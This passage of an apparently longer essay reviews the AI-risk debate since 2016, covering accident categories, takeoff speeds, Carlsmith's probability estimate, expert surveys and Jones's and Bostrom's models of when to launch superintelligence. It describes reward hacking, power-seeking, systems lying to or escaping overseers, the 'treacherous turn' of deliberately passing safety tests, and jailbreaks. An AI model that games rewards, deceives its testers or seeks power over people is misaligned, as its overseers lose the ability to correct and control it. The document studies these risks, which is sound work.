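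Vinding, who aims to reduce suffering, applies this point to long-term work too. He argues that influencing many moderately important outcomes, each fairly probable and open to change, may do more good than influencing a few extreme ones. Promoting moral concern for neglected beings would be useful whether people or machines shape the future. In *What does a future dominated by AI imply?*, he adds that AI might take many decades or even centuries to become dominant, and that such gradual scenarios could be likely and highly consequential. Someone preparing for them would have less reason to hurry to produce a complete theory of alignment and more reason to build institutions that can correct mistakes.

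How much other causes lose to AI safety also depends on the kind of safety work. A theory that applies only if one machine takes over the world within days has no value if that doesn't happen. Methods for checking what a complex program will do, which the AAAI panel recommended even though it doubted an intelligence explosion, would also help keep ordinary software from failing in hospitals and power grids.

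## 2016–2024: Reasons for safety work that need no singularity

The AAAI panel had recommended research on how complex AI systems behave, but only in general terms. Seven years later, in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah et al., 2016), six researchers from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley gave the field five specific problems to work on, each a way a machine learning system might cause an accident. The researchers thought people could discuss accidents productively without invoking superintelligence, and that extreme scenarios tended to make discussion speculative and imprecise. They also expected the same problems to matter more as AI became more capable.

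Thorstad's objections to the growth assumptions do not affect this case for safety research. But the case doesn't show that AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Over the next eight years, other writers tried to argue for this possibility without relying on a singularity.

### Accidents in ordinary machine learning

Amodei and his co-authors illustrated their five problems with an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

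- Side effects: a robot that gets credit only for moving a box may knock over a vase on the way.
- Reward hacking: a robot that gets credit for seeing no mess may switch off its own vision.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it can't ask a person about every object.
- Safe exploration: it should experiment with mopping, but not by putting a wet mop in an electrical socket.
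- Distributional shift: habits that are safe in an office may be dangerous on a factory floor.

Protecting the vase is harder than it looks. Designers could penalise the robot for any change from the room's starting state, but then it would also try to stop other people from changing anything. They could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing, but that fails when doing nothing is dangerous, for example when the robot is carrying something heavy. They could also penalise the robot for gaining influence, using a measure from information theory of how precisely it can control its surroundings. But this measure would count a button that cuts the power to a million homes as a single bit of influence, because the button has only two settings.

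Real systems have since failed in similar ways. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a program that earned points in a boat-racing game and learned to circle and collect them instead of trying to win. Another program learned to pick up shields against monsters and kept doing so where there were no monsters. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) compares three of the five problems with real-world cases and focuses on difficulties that the 2016 categories did not cover well.

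These failures justify research on current systems even if AI never improves itself. They are little help in deciding how much priority that research should get, since a boat going round in circles is far less serious than human extinction.

### Gradual takeoff could still be fast

Paul Christiano, one of the six researchers, argued in 2018 that the disagreement about takeoff speed was mainly about what would happen before superintelligence. In the fast scenario, the first very powerful system arrives in a fairly normal world, whereas in his slow scenario, weaker systems have already transformed the economy by then.

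Christiano defined a slow takeoff as one in which world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles in a single year. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, compared with the recent rate of around 3 per cent. If each doubling then took half as long as the last, governments would have only two years between the end of the four-year doubling and the start of the one-year doubling, so even a slow takeoff would be very fast by the standards of lawmaking.

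Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarises Christiano's main reason for expecting gradual AI progress. If people can build something powerful, they could probably have built a slightly worse but still valuable version a little earlier. With many developers looking for anything useful, there should be few sudden jumps.

Yudkowsky disagreed, pointing out that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have not made it a tenth of the way to the Moon. Christiano answered that evolution did not select chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas AI developers try to make every version useful. Yudkowsky also thought that regulation and slow adoption could keep AI's economic effects small until a system was capable enough to kill everyone.

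Christiano's argument is most convincing for abilities that developers measure and sell. By his own reasoning, abilities that nobody is trying to improve can change abruptly. The ability to deceive overseers could be one of them, so smooth economic growth would not guarantee that danger rises smoothly.

Tom Davidson later modelled a gradual takeoff in a report for Open Philanthropy. He started from the computing power needed to train human-level AI with 2020 methods. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected AI to go from being able to do 20 per cent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to all of them in about three years, with significantly superhuman AI following within another year. The summary compares this takeoff to skiing down Mount Everest, which is deadly even though the slope is continuous.

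A gradual takeoff makes some safety work easier. A textbook from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, gives the example of "jailbreaks", tricks that get a language model to ignore its restrictions. Today developers can fix these in the next version, but in a fast takeoff they might have to find them all before releasing a system that is too powerful to modify safely. *How do takeoff speeds affect the probability of bad outcomes?* concludes that slow takeoff is probably safer, though not in every respect, because society would already be going through enormous changes when the most dangerous systems appeared. Careful developers would also have to make safe systems that could compete with their rivals' reckless ones.

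### Carlsmith's six premises

The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, then at Open Philanthropy, made the most detailed argument for existential risk from AI without a singularity. His report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) did not assume a fast takeoff, an intelligence explosion or a single dominant project. It considered AI systems that meet three conditions: they outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research or persuasion; they make and carry out plans; and they understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans.

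He then gave each step towards catastrophe a probability, assuming that the steps before it had happened.

| By 2070 | Probability of this step | All steps so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
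| Some systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5 per cent, then raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He regarded all these numbers as unstable. His low and high guesses for the individual steps produced totals from about 1 per cent to about 40 per cent.

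Much of the early uncertainty was about whether anyone would build such systems. If the first two steps are certain and the others stay as they were, the overall probability is 9.9 per cent. Treating those two steps as nearly certain is much easier to defend now than it was in 2021. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, writes that today's leading systems are capable enough at programming, mathematics, research and sustained work to make even recursive self-improvement plausible. The remaining disagreement is mostly about whether those systems will seek power and whether people can stop them.

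Like Vinding's calculation, this one may come out too low because it has so many steps. Carlsmith got about 5 per cent again with a three-step version, but he had deliberately made the two versions agree, so this is not an independent check. He also pointed out that catastrophe could happen in ways that skip some of the steps, which would make his total too low. But he worried that his estimate might be too high because most of the people he discussed the subject with were already concerned about it.

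Many of the philosophical objections are to the step about building safe systems. Bales and colleagues discuss Eric Drexler's view that people can build very capable AI without giving it goals of its own, and Ben Goertzel's point that real systems will get their goals from human intentions and training, so it matters little what a randomly chosen mind would want. They also respond to the older hope that intelligence brings benevolence, replying that many intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity.

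Carlsmith did not try to work out which safety measures would reduce the risk or how they compare with work on other problems, so donors can't set a budget from his estimate alone.

### Thorstad's three hurdles

Thorstad welcomed attempts to do without the singularity hypothesis but argued that they face three hurdles which Bostrom's 2014 argument for a rapid takeover avoids.

Carlsmith argues that many AI systems could disempower people while competing with one another, so no single system has to dominate. The risk would therefore remain even if slow progress gave rivals time to catch up. Humans as a group similarly control what happens to the world's chimpanzees, although no individual human rules them.

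This works only if a large share of the most capable systems are misaligned. If most are reliable, they can help people find and restrain the rest, as Carlsmith accepts. It therefore matters a lot whether different companies' systems fail in the same way. Companies that use similar training methods may produce systems with similar flaws, and having many developers would then offer less protection than it seems to.

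Carlsmith also doubted that people would make good use of the extra time. He expected "warning shots", in which weaker systems lie or try to escape and their developers catch them. But training a system not to lie may only teach it to avoid lies that people can detect. More capable systems might also hide their misbehaviour, as in Bostrom's treacherous turn, so the warnings could stop before anyone had solved the problem. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore treats a system's knowledge of whether it is in training or in use as a separate precondition. Even clear warnings may not be enough. Carlsmith compared this to climate change, where scientists began to reach a consensus in the 1980s and emissions remained a problem decades later.

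To explain how AI could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, Carlsmith replaced Bostrom's "cognitive superpowers" with more ordinary abilities, such as hacking, making money and influencing people. Thorstad thinks it would take much more argument to show that these abilities could cause such a catastrophe. He notes growing agreement that even someone who used every nuclear weapon to try to kill everyone would probably fall far short.

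Carlsmith's catastrophe requires only that people permanently lose control of their future, not that everyone is killed. Bales and his co-authors add two ways for AI to gain power without being superintelligent. Software is easy to copy, so capable systems could become extremely numerous and act together. People might also hand over power voluntarily, as an army would if it let AI control its drones.

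These replies make the scenario more plausible, but they don't show every step from useful machines to permanent human defeat. Carlsmith lists obstacles, such as the billions of dollars that chip factories cost and the difficulty of hiding large projects. His 40 per cent for this step is a judgement, and another careful person could put it at 4 per cent, which would cut his original total to about 0.5 per cent. I think the replies support this step least.

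**Why act now?** Thorstad argues that if the danger is distant, research on today's systems may prove irrelevant. Safety methods for the rule-based programs of the 1980s would probably help little with deep learning. Later generations will also know more and may have more money.

In *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute say that their argument for extinction holds whether AI overtakes people quickly or slowly. But they think AI may have thresholds like the one in a nuclear reactor, where a little more uranium turns a reaction that dies out into one that runs away. Since nobody knows where the thresholds are, they want people to act before AI gets close to surpassing humans. The possibility of a fast takeoff is therefore part of their case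 for urgency.

Some of the early work has lasted. Reward hacking was on the 2016 list, and Bales and his co-authors still treated misspecified rewards as a main source of misalignment in 2024. This is evidence that researchers can identify lasting problems early, though that is easier than finding lasting solutions. The danger also looks much less distant than it did when Thorstad wrote. Conitzer says that recursive self-improvement was an abstract, futuristic idea until recently and that companies are now starting to pursue it.

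### What AI researchers expected

The research group AI Impacts surveyed machine learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the largest of these surveys. The team contacted people who had recently published at six leading venues, and 2,778 of them, or 15 per cent, responded. Most participants saw only some of the questions.

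About 300 respondents assessed a version of the intelligence explosion argument, in which a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years once AI does nearly all research and development. The median answer was that this had an "about even chance" of being broadly correct, the same as in 2016 and 2022. The median respondent also gave a 20 per cent chance of dramatically faster progress within two years of machines outperforming people at every task, and an 80 per cent chance within thirty years.

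Over the same period, researchers' forecasts of when such machines would arrive changed a lot. The combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance by 2060 in 2022, and by 2047 in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. These dates depend heavily on the wording of the question. When the question was about automating all occupations, which sounds like nearly the same thing, the date was 2116.

Support for safety research also grew. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that just under half of respondents to the 2016 survey wanted society to give AI safety research more priority. By 2023 the figure was 70 per cent. The survey defined safety research broadly, as anything mainly meant to reduce AI's risks, including policy research and work to make algorithms easier to understand. People could want more of it without expecting an intelligence explosion or fearing extinction, although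 the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5 per cent chance.

The answers about alignment were less favourable to early work. Of the respondents, 54 per cent called it a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, and 57 per cent thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it was more valuable to work on now. Many seem to have agreed with Thorstad about the timing even though they shared Yudkowsky's view of the problem.

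These surveys are now historical, and AI experts' forecasts have often fallen behind actual progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a panel forecast AI's accuracy on a difficult programming test. The median expert expected 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of the problems.

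Experts on the same panel, known as LEAP, also predicted what share of the panel would choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to AI progress by 2030. Early reports presented the result as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion of *Introducing LEAP*.

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked more directly about self-improving AI. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, and 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading companies, who see more of the technology but also have a greater stake in it. The sample is small and not random, because the interviewers invited 182 people,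 some for having written about self-improvement and others through a safety research programme.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) also found, in a larger group, that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried about catastrophe. Learning about the arguments may make people worry, or people who already worry may be more likely to read them.

Recent respondents also doubt that existing institutions can cope. The Council on Foreign Relations' 2026 survey, reported in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing*, found that one of the experts' leading concerns was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to supervise them.

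### Which work can wait

Researchers can choose what to work on without settling the debate over takeoff speed, because some safety work is useful at almost any speed. Other work is valuable mainly if progress is rapid.

| Kind of work | Rapid progress | Gradual progress | Stalled progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research on current models | Provides the methods people will have to start with | Improves with each new model | Still prevents everyday failures |
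| Methods for superhuman systems | Vital, but hard to test in time | Researchers can test them on steadily stronger models | Little immediate use |
| Misuse safeguards | Slow ones must already be in place | Can expand as new abilities appear | Still needed for existing models |
| Monitoring of automated research | May give the only early warning | Shows whether progress is speeding up | Helps confirm the stall |
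| Emergency planning | No time to write plans during the crisis | Smaller incidents can improve the plans | Useful for accidents and attacks |

Monitoring has the strongest case for coming first, because it helps people find out which column they are in. It also needs a baseline, because if companies start measuring how much research their AI systems do only after progress has accelerated, nobody will know how much that amount has changed. Outsiders will need access as well. Of the 25 researchers Field and colleagues interviewed, 17 expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the systems best at AI research to themselves. Nearly all of them favoured more transparency, though they disagreed about setting "red lines" that developers must not cross.

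Measuring speed is not enough. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) examines how a system's safety can weaken or recover over successive rounds of improvement, as AI systems produce training data and revise the tools that later versions use. Small losses could add up. If each new generation of a model kept 98 per cent of the previous one's reliability in refusing dangerous requests, about 82 per cent of the original reliability would remain after ten generations.

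Emergency plans also have to exist beforehand, but they take few resources to prepare. A government can decide now who may order a company to stop a training run, what evidence that person needs and how to check that the company has complied. The details can change later. Misuse safeguards vary more in how early they have to be prepared. A company can update a chatbot's filter in days, so it can often wait to see what people try. Stockpiling protective equipment and passing laws on dangerous biological materials take longer, so that work has to start before people attempt misuse.

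Alignment research on current models is worth doing now in all three cases because it improves existing products. The hardest choice is when to work on methods for superhuman systems. Researchers can already test part of the problem by having a less capable overseer judge a more capable model on questions whose answers the researchers know. That work should start early, since it may take several attempts to learn what fails. Detailed safeguards for a design that nobody has built can wait until there is something to test them on, or until AI can do much of the research. Forethought later considered waiting for AI help on many other problems too. Because researchers would need a way to check that help, work on methods for verifying AI-produced safety research can't wait.

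## 2023–2026: Weighing faster benefits against catastrophe

Holding AI back while safety research catches up also delays any benefits it would bring. Max More made that complaint in 2000, when the benefits were mostly hypothetical. By 2023, AI was improving quickly enough for economists and philosophers to ask how large a risk of catastrophe its benefits could justify, and how long people should wait to reduce that risk.

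### Abundance soon, or a ban

Dario Amodei, who was first author on *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, went on to run the AI company Anthropic. In 2024 he published the essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (the critical study of Kurzweil's predictions has the same title), in which he imagined AI as a "country of geniuses" in a data centre. The Swedish mathematician Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, describes the essay's central vision as a century of scientific progress in a decade. Amodei thought human lifespans might double, to about 150 years.

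Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar case in his 2025 essay *The Gentle Singularity*. He wrote that the takeoff had started but people would experience it as a series of manageable changes, with intelligence and energy becoming abundant in the 2030s. He wanted developers to solve alignment first, then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Neither essay estimates how much risk these benefits would justify.

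Yudkowsky and Soares think the first superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, so they expect almost no benefit from it. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) summarises the proposal in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) as a treaty with no end date, under which nations would enforce a global ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. They still seem to want superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay, and suggest genetically engineering exceptionally intelligent people to help the world through the transition.

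Bostrom replies that one could also say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies", since ageing and disease will otherwise kill everyone now alive. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of those deaths, a ten-year delay would lead to about 620 million deaths, while extinction would kill more than eight billion people. Counting only deaths among people now alive, the delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by about eight percentage points.

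### Jones's planner

The economist Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, considers money before longevity. He imagines a planner who chooses how many years, T, to run an AI that speeds up economic growth. Each year of use raises everyone's consumption at a rate g and carries a risk δ of ending humanity:

c = c₀e^(gT) and S = e^(−δT)

Let c be consumption per person, c₀ its starting level and S the chance that humanity survives. The planner maximises S × u(c), where u(c) is the well-being a person gets from consuming c, and being dead counts as zero.

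Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

δ × v(c) < g

where v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and puts consumption per person at about $40,000, so v is roughly 6. If the AI adds 10 per cent growth and carries a 1 per cent risk, another year costs the equivalent of 6 per cent of consumption and brings in 10 per cent. The planner carries on. As people get richer, they have more to lose by dying, so v rises. When it reaches g/δ, which is 10 in this case, the planner stops.

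When that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. If today's consumption is 1, then v = 6 + ln c, and v reaches 10 once consumption has grown by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10 per cent growth a year this takes 40 years, and the chance of surviving them is e^(−0.4), or 67 per cent. The planner therefore accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for a 55-fold rise in living standards.

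Economists measure this loss of value with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, which is 1 for logarithmic utility. If γ is 2, each doubling of consumption adds only half as much well-being as the one before. Matching Jones's value of life then gives u = 7 − 1/c. Well-being is 6 today and can never exceed 7, so a fairly comfortable person has little to gain from more money.

| Risk aversion (γ) | Consumption when the planner stops | Years of use | Total risk of extinction |
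|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (logarithmic) | 55 times today's | 40 | 33% |
| 2 | 1.57 times | 4.5 | 4% |
| 3 | 1.27 times | 2.4 | 2% |

When γ is 2, even a singularity that made everyone infinitely rich would raise well-being only from 6 to 7, so a planner should refuse a one-time gamble on it if the risk of extinction is above one in seven. When γ is 3, the limit is one in thirteen. With logarithmic utility, well-being has no ceiling, so infinite wealth would justify any risk short of certain extinction.

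The figures in the table assume a yearly risk of 1 per cent. At 2 per cent, the first year's risk is equivalent to losing 12 per cent of consumption, which exceeds the 10 per cent gain. The planner should then never switch the AI on, whichever row of the table applies. Under logarithmic utility, this changes the best plan from 40 years of use to none. Jones says he made up both risk figures.

The answer also depends on how much a person consumes. When γ is 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American has a v of only 2.5. For that person, a 2 per cent yearly risk is equivalent to losing 5 per cent of consumption, while the gain is still 10 per cent. A poorer person might therefore reasonably want to continue when a richer one would stop.

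The prospect of longer lives makes even cautious planners more willing to take risks. A second car adds less to a rich person's well-being than the first, but medical progress gives them more years to enjoy what they have. Jones says that these gains and existential risk are both measured in lives. He finds that if AI would greatly reduce mortality, large risks of extinction can be tolerable even when γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, is 2 or more.

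Jones's simple model leaves out two reasons to stop, at least for a while, which are that the economy can grow without advanced AI and that research might lower the risk. Bostrom notes that Tom Houlden extended Jones's work in 2024 to include both. If safety can improve, the planner can also pause now and use the AI later.

### Bostrom's break-even risk

In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom left person-affecting utilitarians to balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of catastrophe. He makes that calculation in his 2026 paper. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the common comparison with Russian roulette.

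He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person now alive has about 40 years left. Bostrom assumes that an aligned superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, permanently. At about 0.07 per cent a year, that means a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch kills everyone, it raises life expectancy when

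(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any x below 97 per cent. If medicine improved much less and people could expect 60 years instead of 40, the limit would be 33 per cent. Amodei's lifespan of 150 would leave the average person about 120 more years and put the limit at 67 per cent.

This calculation assumes that people can only act now or never. In Bostrom's next model, they can wait while safety research lowers the risk. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent and research removes a tenth of it each year. Waiting a year cuts it to 18 per cent and raises the chance of a successful launch from 80 to 82 per cent, a relative improvement of 1 in 40. But in the model each person has a 1-in-40 chance of dying during that year, so the gain and the loss cancel out almost exactly.

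In general, life expectancy is highest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + s)

Here m₀ is the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400) and s is the continuous rate of safety progress. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, s is about 0.105 and the launch should happen when the risk falls to 18.6 per cent, whatever the initial risk.

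| Share of risk removed each year | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | launch now | launch now | launch now | launch now |
| 1% | launch now | launch now | launch now | 31.4 years |
| 10% | launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2.0 years |

(Bostrom's own table gives 14.3 years in place of 31.4, a misprint that a reader found by running the formula.)

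The longest waits come when the danger is great and safety research is slow but still useful. A short wait is enough if research is very fast, and if it achieves nothing, people die during the wait without superintelligence becoming any safer. At an initial risk of 99 per cent, which is close to what Yudkowsky and Soares believe, the best wait is 15.9 years if research removes a tenth of the risk each year and 58 years if it removes a thousandth. If research removes none, superintelligence should never be launched at this level of risk. Someone who cares only about people now alive could therefore support a ban lasting decades if they thought the risk was high enough.

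The short waits in the table depend on an unrealistic death rate of one person in 40 each year. That would mean about 200 million deaths a year, three times the rate of 170,000 a day that Bostrom cites. People can have an average of 40 years left even if far fewer die in the near future, because most people die old. The unrealistic rate doesn't affect the 97 per cent figure, but it makes short delays look much more harmful than they are. With a death rate of 0.8 per cent, close to the real one, the best wait at a 20 per cent risk and 10 per cent progress rises from eight months to almost eleven years. It would be somewhat shorter if the calculation allowed for people ageing in the meantime.

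### Discounting, better lives and caution

Bostrom also considers the case where people value distant years of life less than near ones. This weakens the case for rushing, because most of the benefit of superintelligence lies centuries away. At a discount rate of 3 per cent, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 32.6 years today, and one of 40 years is worth 18.2. The highest acceptable risk in the choice between now and never then falls from 97 to 44 per cent.

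If life after the launch would also be twice as good, the limit rises to 72 per cent. Finally, Bostrom allows for people who value their thousandth year less than their fiftieth and would refuse a coin toss that would either double their lifespan or kill them. He bases the measure of this caution, γ, on health economics, where researchers typically estimate it at about 0.26, far below the values that made Jones's planner cautious.

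| Assumptions (each row adds to the one above) | 20% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 10% progress | 50% risk, 1% progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | 8 months | 9.4 years | launch now |
| 3% discount rate | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 29.1 years |
| Life twice as good after launch | launch now | 6.7 years | launch now |
| Extra years worth less and less | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 4.4 years |

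These adjustments change the wait by a few years at most when safety research makes good progress, but when it is slow they can change the answer from launching immediately to waiting three decades. Nobody has measured how much existential risk a year of safety research removes, so it is hard to know which column applies.

### A pause at the last moment

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest after people have built a system capable of superintelligence but before they release it, because researchers can then study the system itself and use it to help with the research. Until that point, they can study only its weaker predecessors. He therefore separates the time it takes to reach that capability from any pause that follows.

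In one of his scenarios, the capability is five years away and research removes 5 per cent of the remaining risk each year until then. Once the system exists, research removes 70 per cent of the remaining risk a year for the first 3.6 months, 25 per cent for the next year, 5 per cent for the following five years and 2 per cent after that. The first 3.6 months would remove as large a share of the risk as seven years of the earlier research. With the same discounting and caution as in the last row of the table above, the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk today is 5 per cent, nine months if it is 20 per cent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 per cent.

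In the last of these cases, people would launch at an extinction risk of about 20 per cent. If they could also speed up the first stage, the best choice in the model is to skip the five years and launch 1.3 years from now, at a risk of about 26 per cent. Bostrom sums up this approach as "swift to harbor, slow to berth".

He also models safety tests, each of which a system with a 30 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe fails 30 per cent of the time. People launch sooner when a system keeps passing and later when it keeps failing. In the scenario with five years to go, testing lengthens the average pause from 1.3 to 3.2 years and cuts the average risk at launch from 20 to 17 per cent. In another scenario, testing shortens the pause by two years and raises the risk slightly, because people wait less for systems that look safe.

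The late pause depends on the burst of safety progress, whose size Bostrom assumed, and on the system being safe to study. His earlier idea of the treacherous turn gives a reason for doubt, since a system that understands its situation might deliberately pass the tests. A dangerous system could also do harm inside the laboratory before anyone releases it. If so, going faster at first would use up preparation time, and the pause meant to make up for it would come too late.

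Competition is another obstacle. The simplest pause is for the leading developer to use up its lead on extra precautions, which needs no new law and ends when a rival catches up. But Bostrom puts the current lead at a few months, less than many of his recommended pauses. (Anthropic's delay of at least six weeks before training its next model, announced in November 2026, shows that a company can slow down voluntarily, though at a much earlier stage.)

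A government could order a longer pause, but it might exempt military projects and so move the work out of public view. An international agreement could cover those projects if inspectors could check data centres. Bostrom worries that the inspectors' powers might grow into a worldwide tyranny, or that a temporary ban might become permanent. Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance explosively once the pause ended. One reader objected that most of these problems are failures to pause properly. A treaty that covers chips and algorithms, as Yudkowsky and Soares propose, would prevent that explosive advance, but it would need the most intrusive enforcement.

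### The people left out of the calculation

Häggström was shocked that Bostrom, a founder of existential risk research, had written a paper that seemed to favour rushing. His first objection is that Bostrom counts only people now alive. Bostrom says so openly and leaves future generations for later work, but Häggström regards this as a way to avoid responsibility, because misaligned AI might destroy everything before the later work appears.

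Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, argued in the comments on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that if earlier generations had reasoned this way, they would have gambled everything on tiny chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom had already told another critic that he would not defend the person-affecting view as the correct one. He thought it might be included in a "moral parliament", a way of making decisions by weighing several ethical theories. In his exchange with Habryka, he pointed out that his earlier papers had explored the opposite view, which is even further from how governments behave.

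Even a little concern for future people makes the best wait much longer. Another commenter reran the model for people willing to give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of later generations. With an initial risk of 20 per cent that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best wait rose from eight months to eleven years. Life expectancy fell from 1,120 years to about 1,008, while the risk of extinction at launch fell from about 19 per cent to 6. Since such a long delay reduces life expectancy by only a tenth, the exact dates in Bostrom's tables deserve little weight even on his own assumptions.

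Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained that the model also misrepresents people now alive, because a count of healthy years leaves out their wish for their children to be happy and the world not to end. Bostrom replied that love for children favours waiting but love for ageing parents favours hurrying, and he expects the two to roughly cancel out. Even if that is true of family ties, it doesn't answer Kulveit's point about the world ending, which Bostrom said belonged in a separate analysis of existential risk.

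It is unclear how much ordinary people care about extinction itself. Häggström expects that most would reject even a 1 per cent chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. A defender of Bostrom cited a survey by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked directly did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But Häggström was guessing, and the survey did not cover this bargain.

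### Consent and who gets the extra years

Häggström argues that Bostrom's comparison of superintelligence to surgery leaves out the patient's consent, and that nobody should launch superintelligence unless a solid majority of the world's population agrees. He doesn't ask for unanimity, which would amount to a ban. When Kulveit raised a similar complaint, Bostrom replied that the patient would still make the final decision and that his analysis could inform it. But a launch would expose all eight billion people to the risk together, including those who had refused.

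People with different numbers of years left to live would disagree about when to launch superintelligence. If research removes a tenth of the risk each year, Bostrom's formula implies that someone with about eight years left should be willing to launch at a risk of 54 per cent, and someone with 60 years left only at 13 per cent. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to the worst off, many of whom are old, sick or poor, would favour an earlier launch. He rejects the idea that 70 years is enough for anyone. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds were unwilling to give up more than one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health.

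Bostrom's averages also assume that everyone gets the treatment. Several readers doubted this, since the owners of a superintelligence might keep its benefits or use it to dominate everyone else. If only one person in a hundred got 1,400 years and the rest still had 40, average life expectancy would be 53.6 years and the break-even risk would fall from 97 to 25 per cent. At that level, 99 people in every hundred would face a one-in-four risk of death for no benefit. Bostrom excludes the question of which people or countries would gain most from his paper's scope, but it matters as much to a policymaker as how long people would live.

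### What the 97 per cent figure means

Bostrom mentions in a footnote that his "probability of doom" can also stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. One commenter pointed out that, in the simplest model, this makes a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies equivalent to a plan that certainly kills 97 per cent of people and gives the rest 1,400 years each. Almost everyone would find that plan monstrous, even though, unlike extinction, it leaves survivors who could have descendants.

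Bostrom replied that calling a 97 per cent risk "acceptable" based on his model would be highly misleading. The figure is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even, and he built the later models because that calculation leaves so much out. He added that deliberately killing people may differ morally from allowing a technology to develop, even when the numbers are the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. But the original paper labels its table of these figures "Acceptable AI-risk", which makes the misreading easy.

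Häggström worries most about what powerful readers will take from *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026). He fears that, despite its disclaimers, the paper will encourage Amodei, who already wants to press ahead. Bostrom does state that his analysis supports no particular policy. But he also writes in the abstract that "even high catastrophe probabilities are often worth accepting", and this is the part people repeat. The economics blog Marginal Revolution introduced the paper by quoting the abstract.

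### When irreversibility favours waiting

Maximising expected value means multiplying the value of each outcome by its probability and choosing the option with the highest total. The precautionary principle seems to favour waiting because extinction is irreversible, but so are the deaths that occur during the delay. If only people alive today count, extinction is no more irreversible than eight billion separate deaths.

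People who wait can still launch later, but they can't undo a failed launch. Jones cites research by Acemoglu and Lensman showing that if a transformative technology's harms are partly irreversible, it can be best to delay adopting it. But keeping a choice open is valuable only if people might learn something that would change their decision.

Suppose the risk of catastrophe from superintelligence is equally likely to be 2 per cent or 60 per cent, and five years of study would reveal which. On Bostrom's figures, without discounting, launching now gives an expected 966 years of life. Waiting gives about 857, because launching is worthwhile at any risk below 97 per cent and so the study would not change the decision. With a 3 per cent discount rate, that limit falls to 44 per cent, and people would not launch if the study found a 60 per cent risk. Waiting is then worth 23.4 discounted years,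 against 22.5 for launching now, and it remains the better choice if the study takes up to about eight and a half years.

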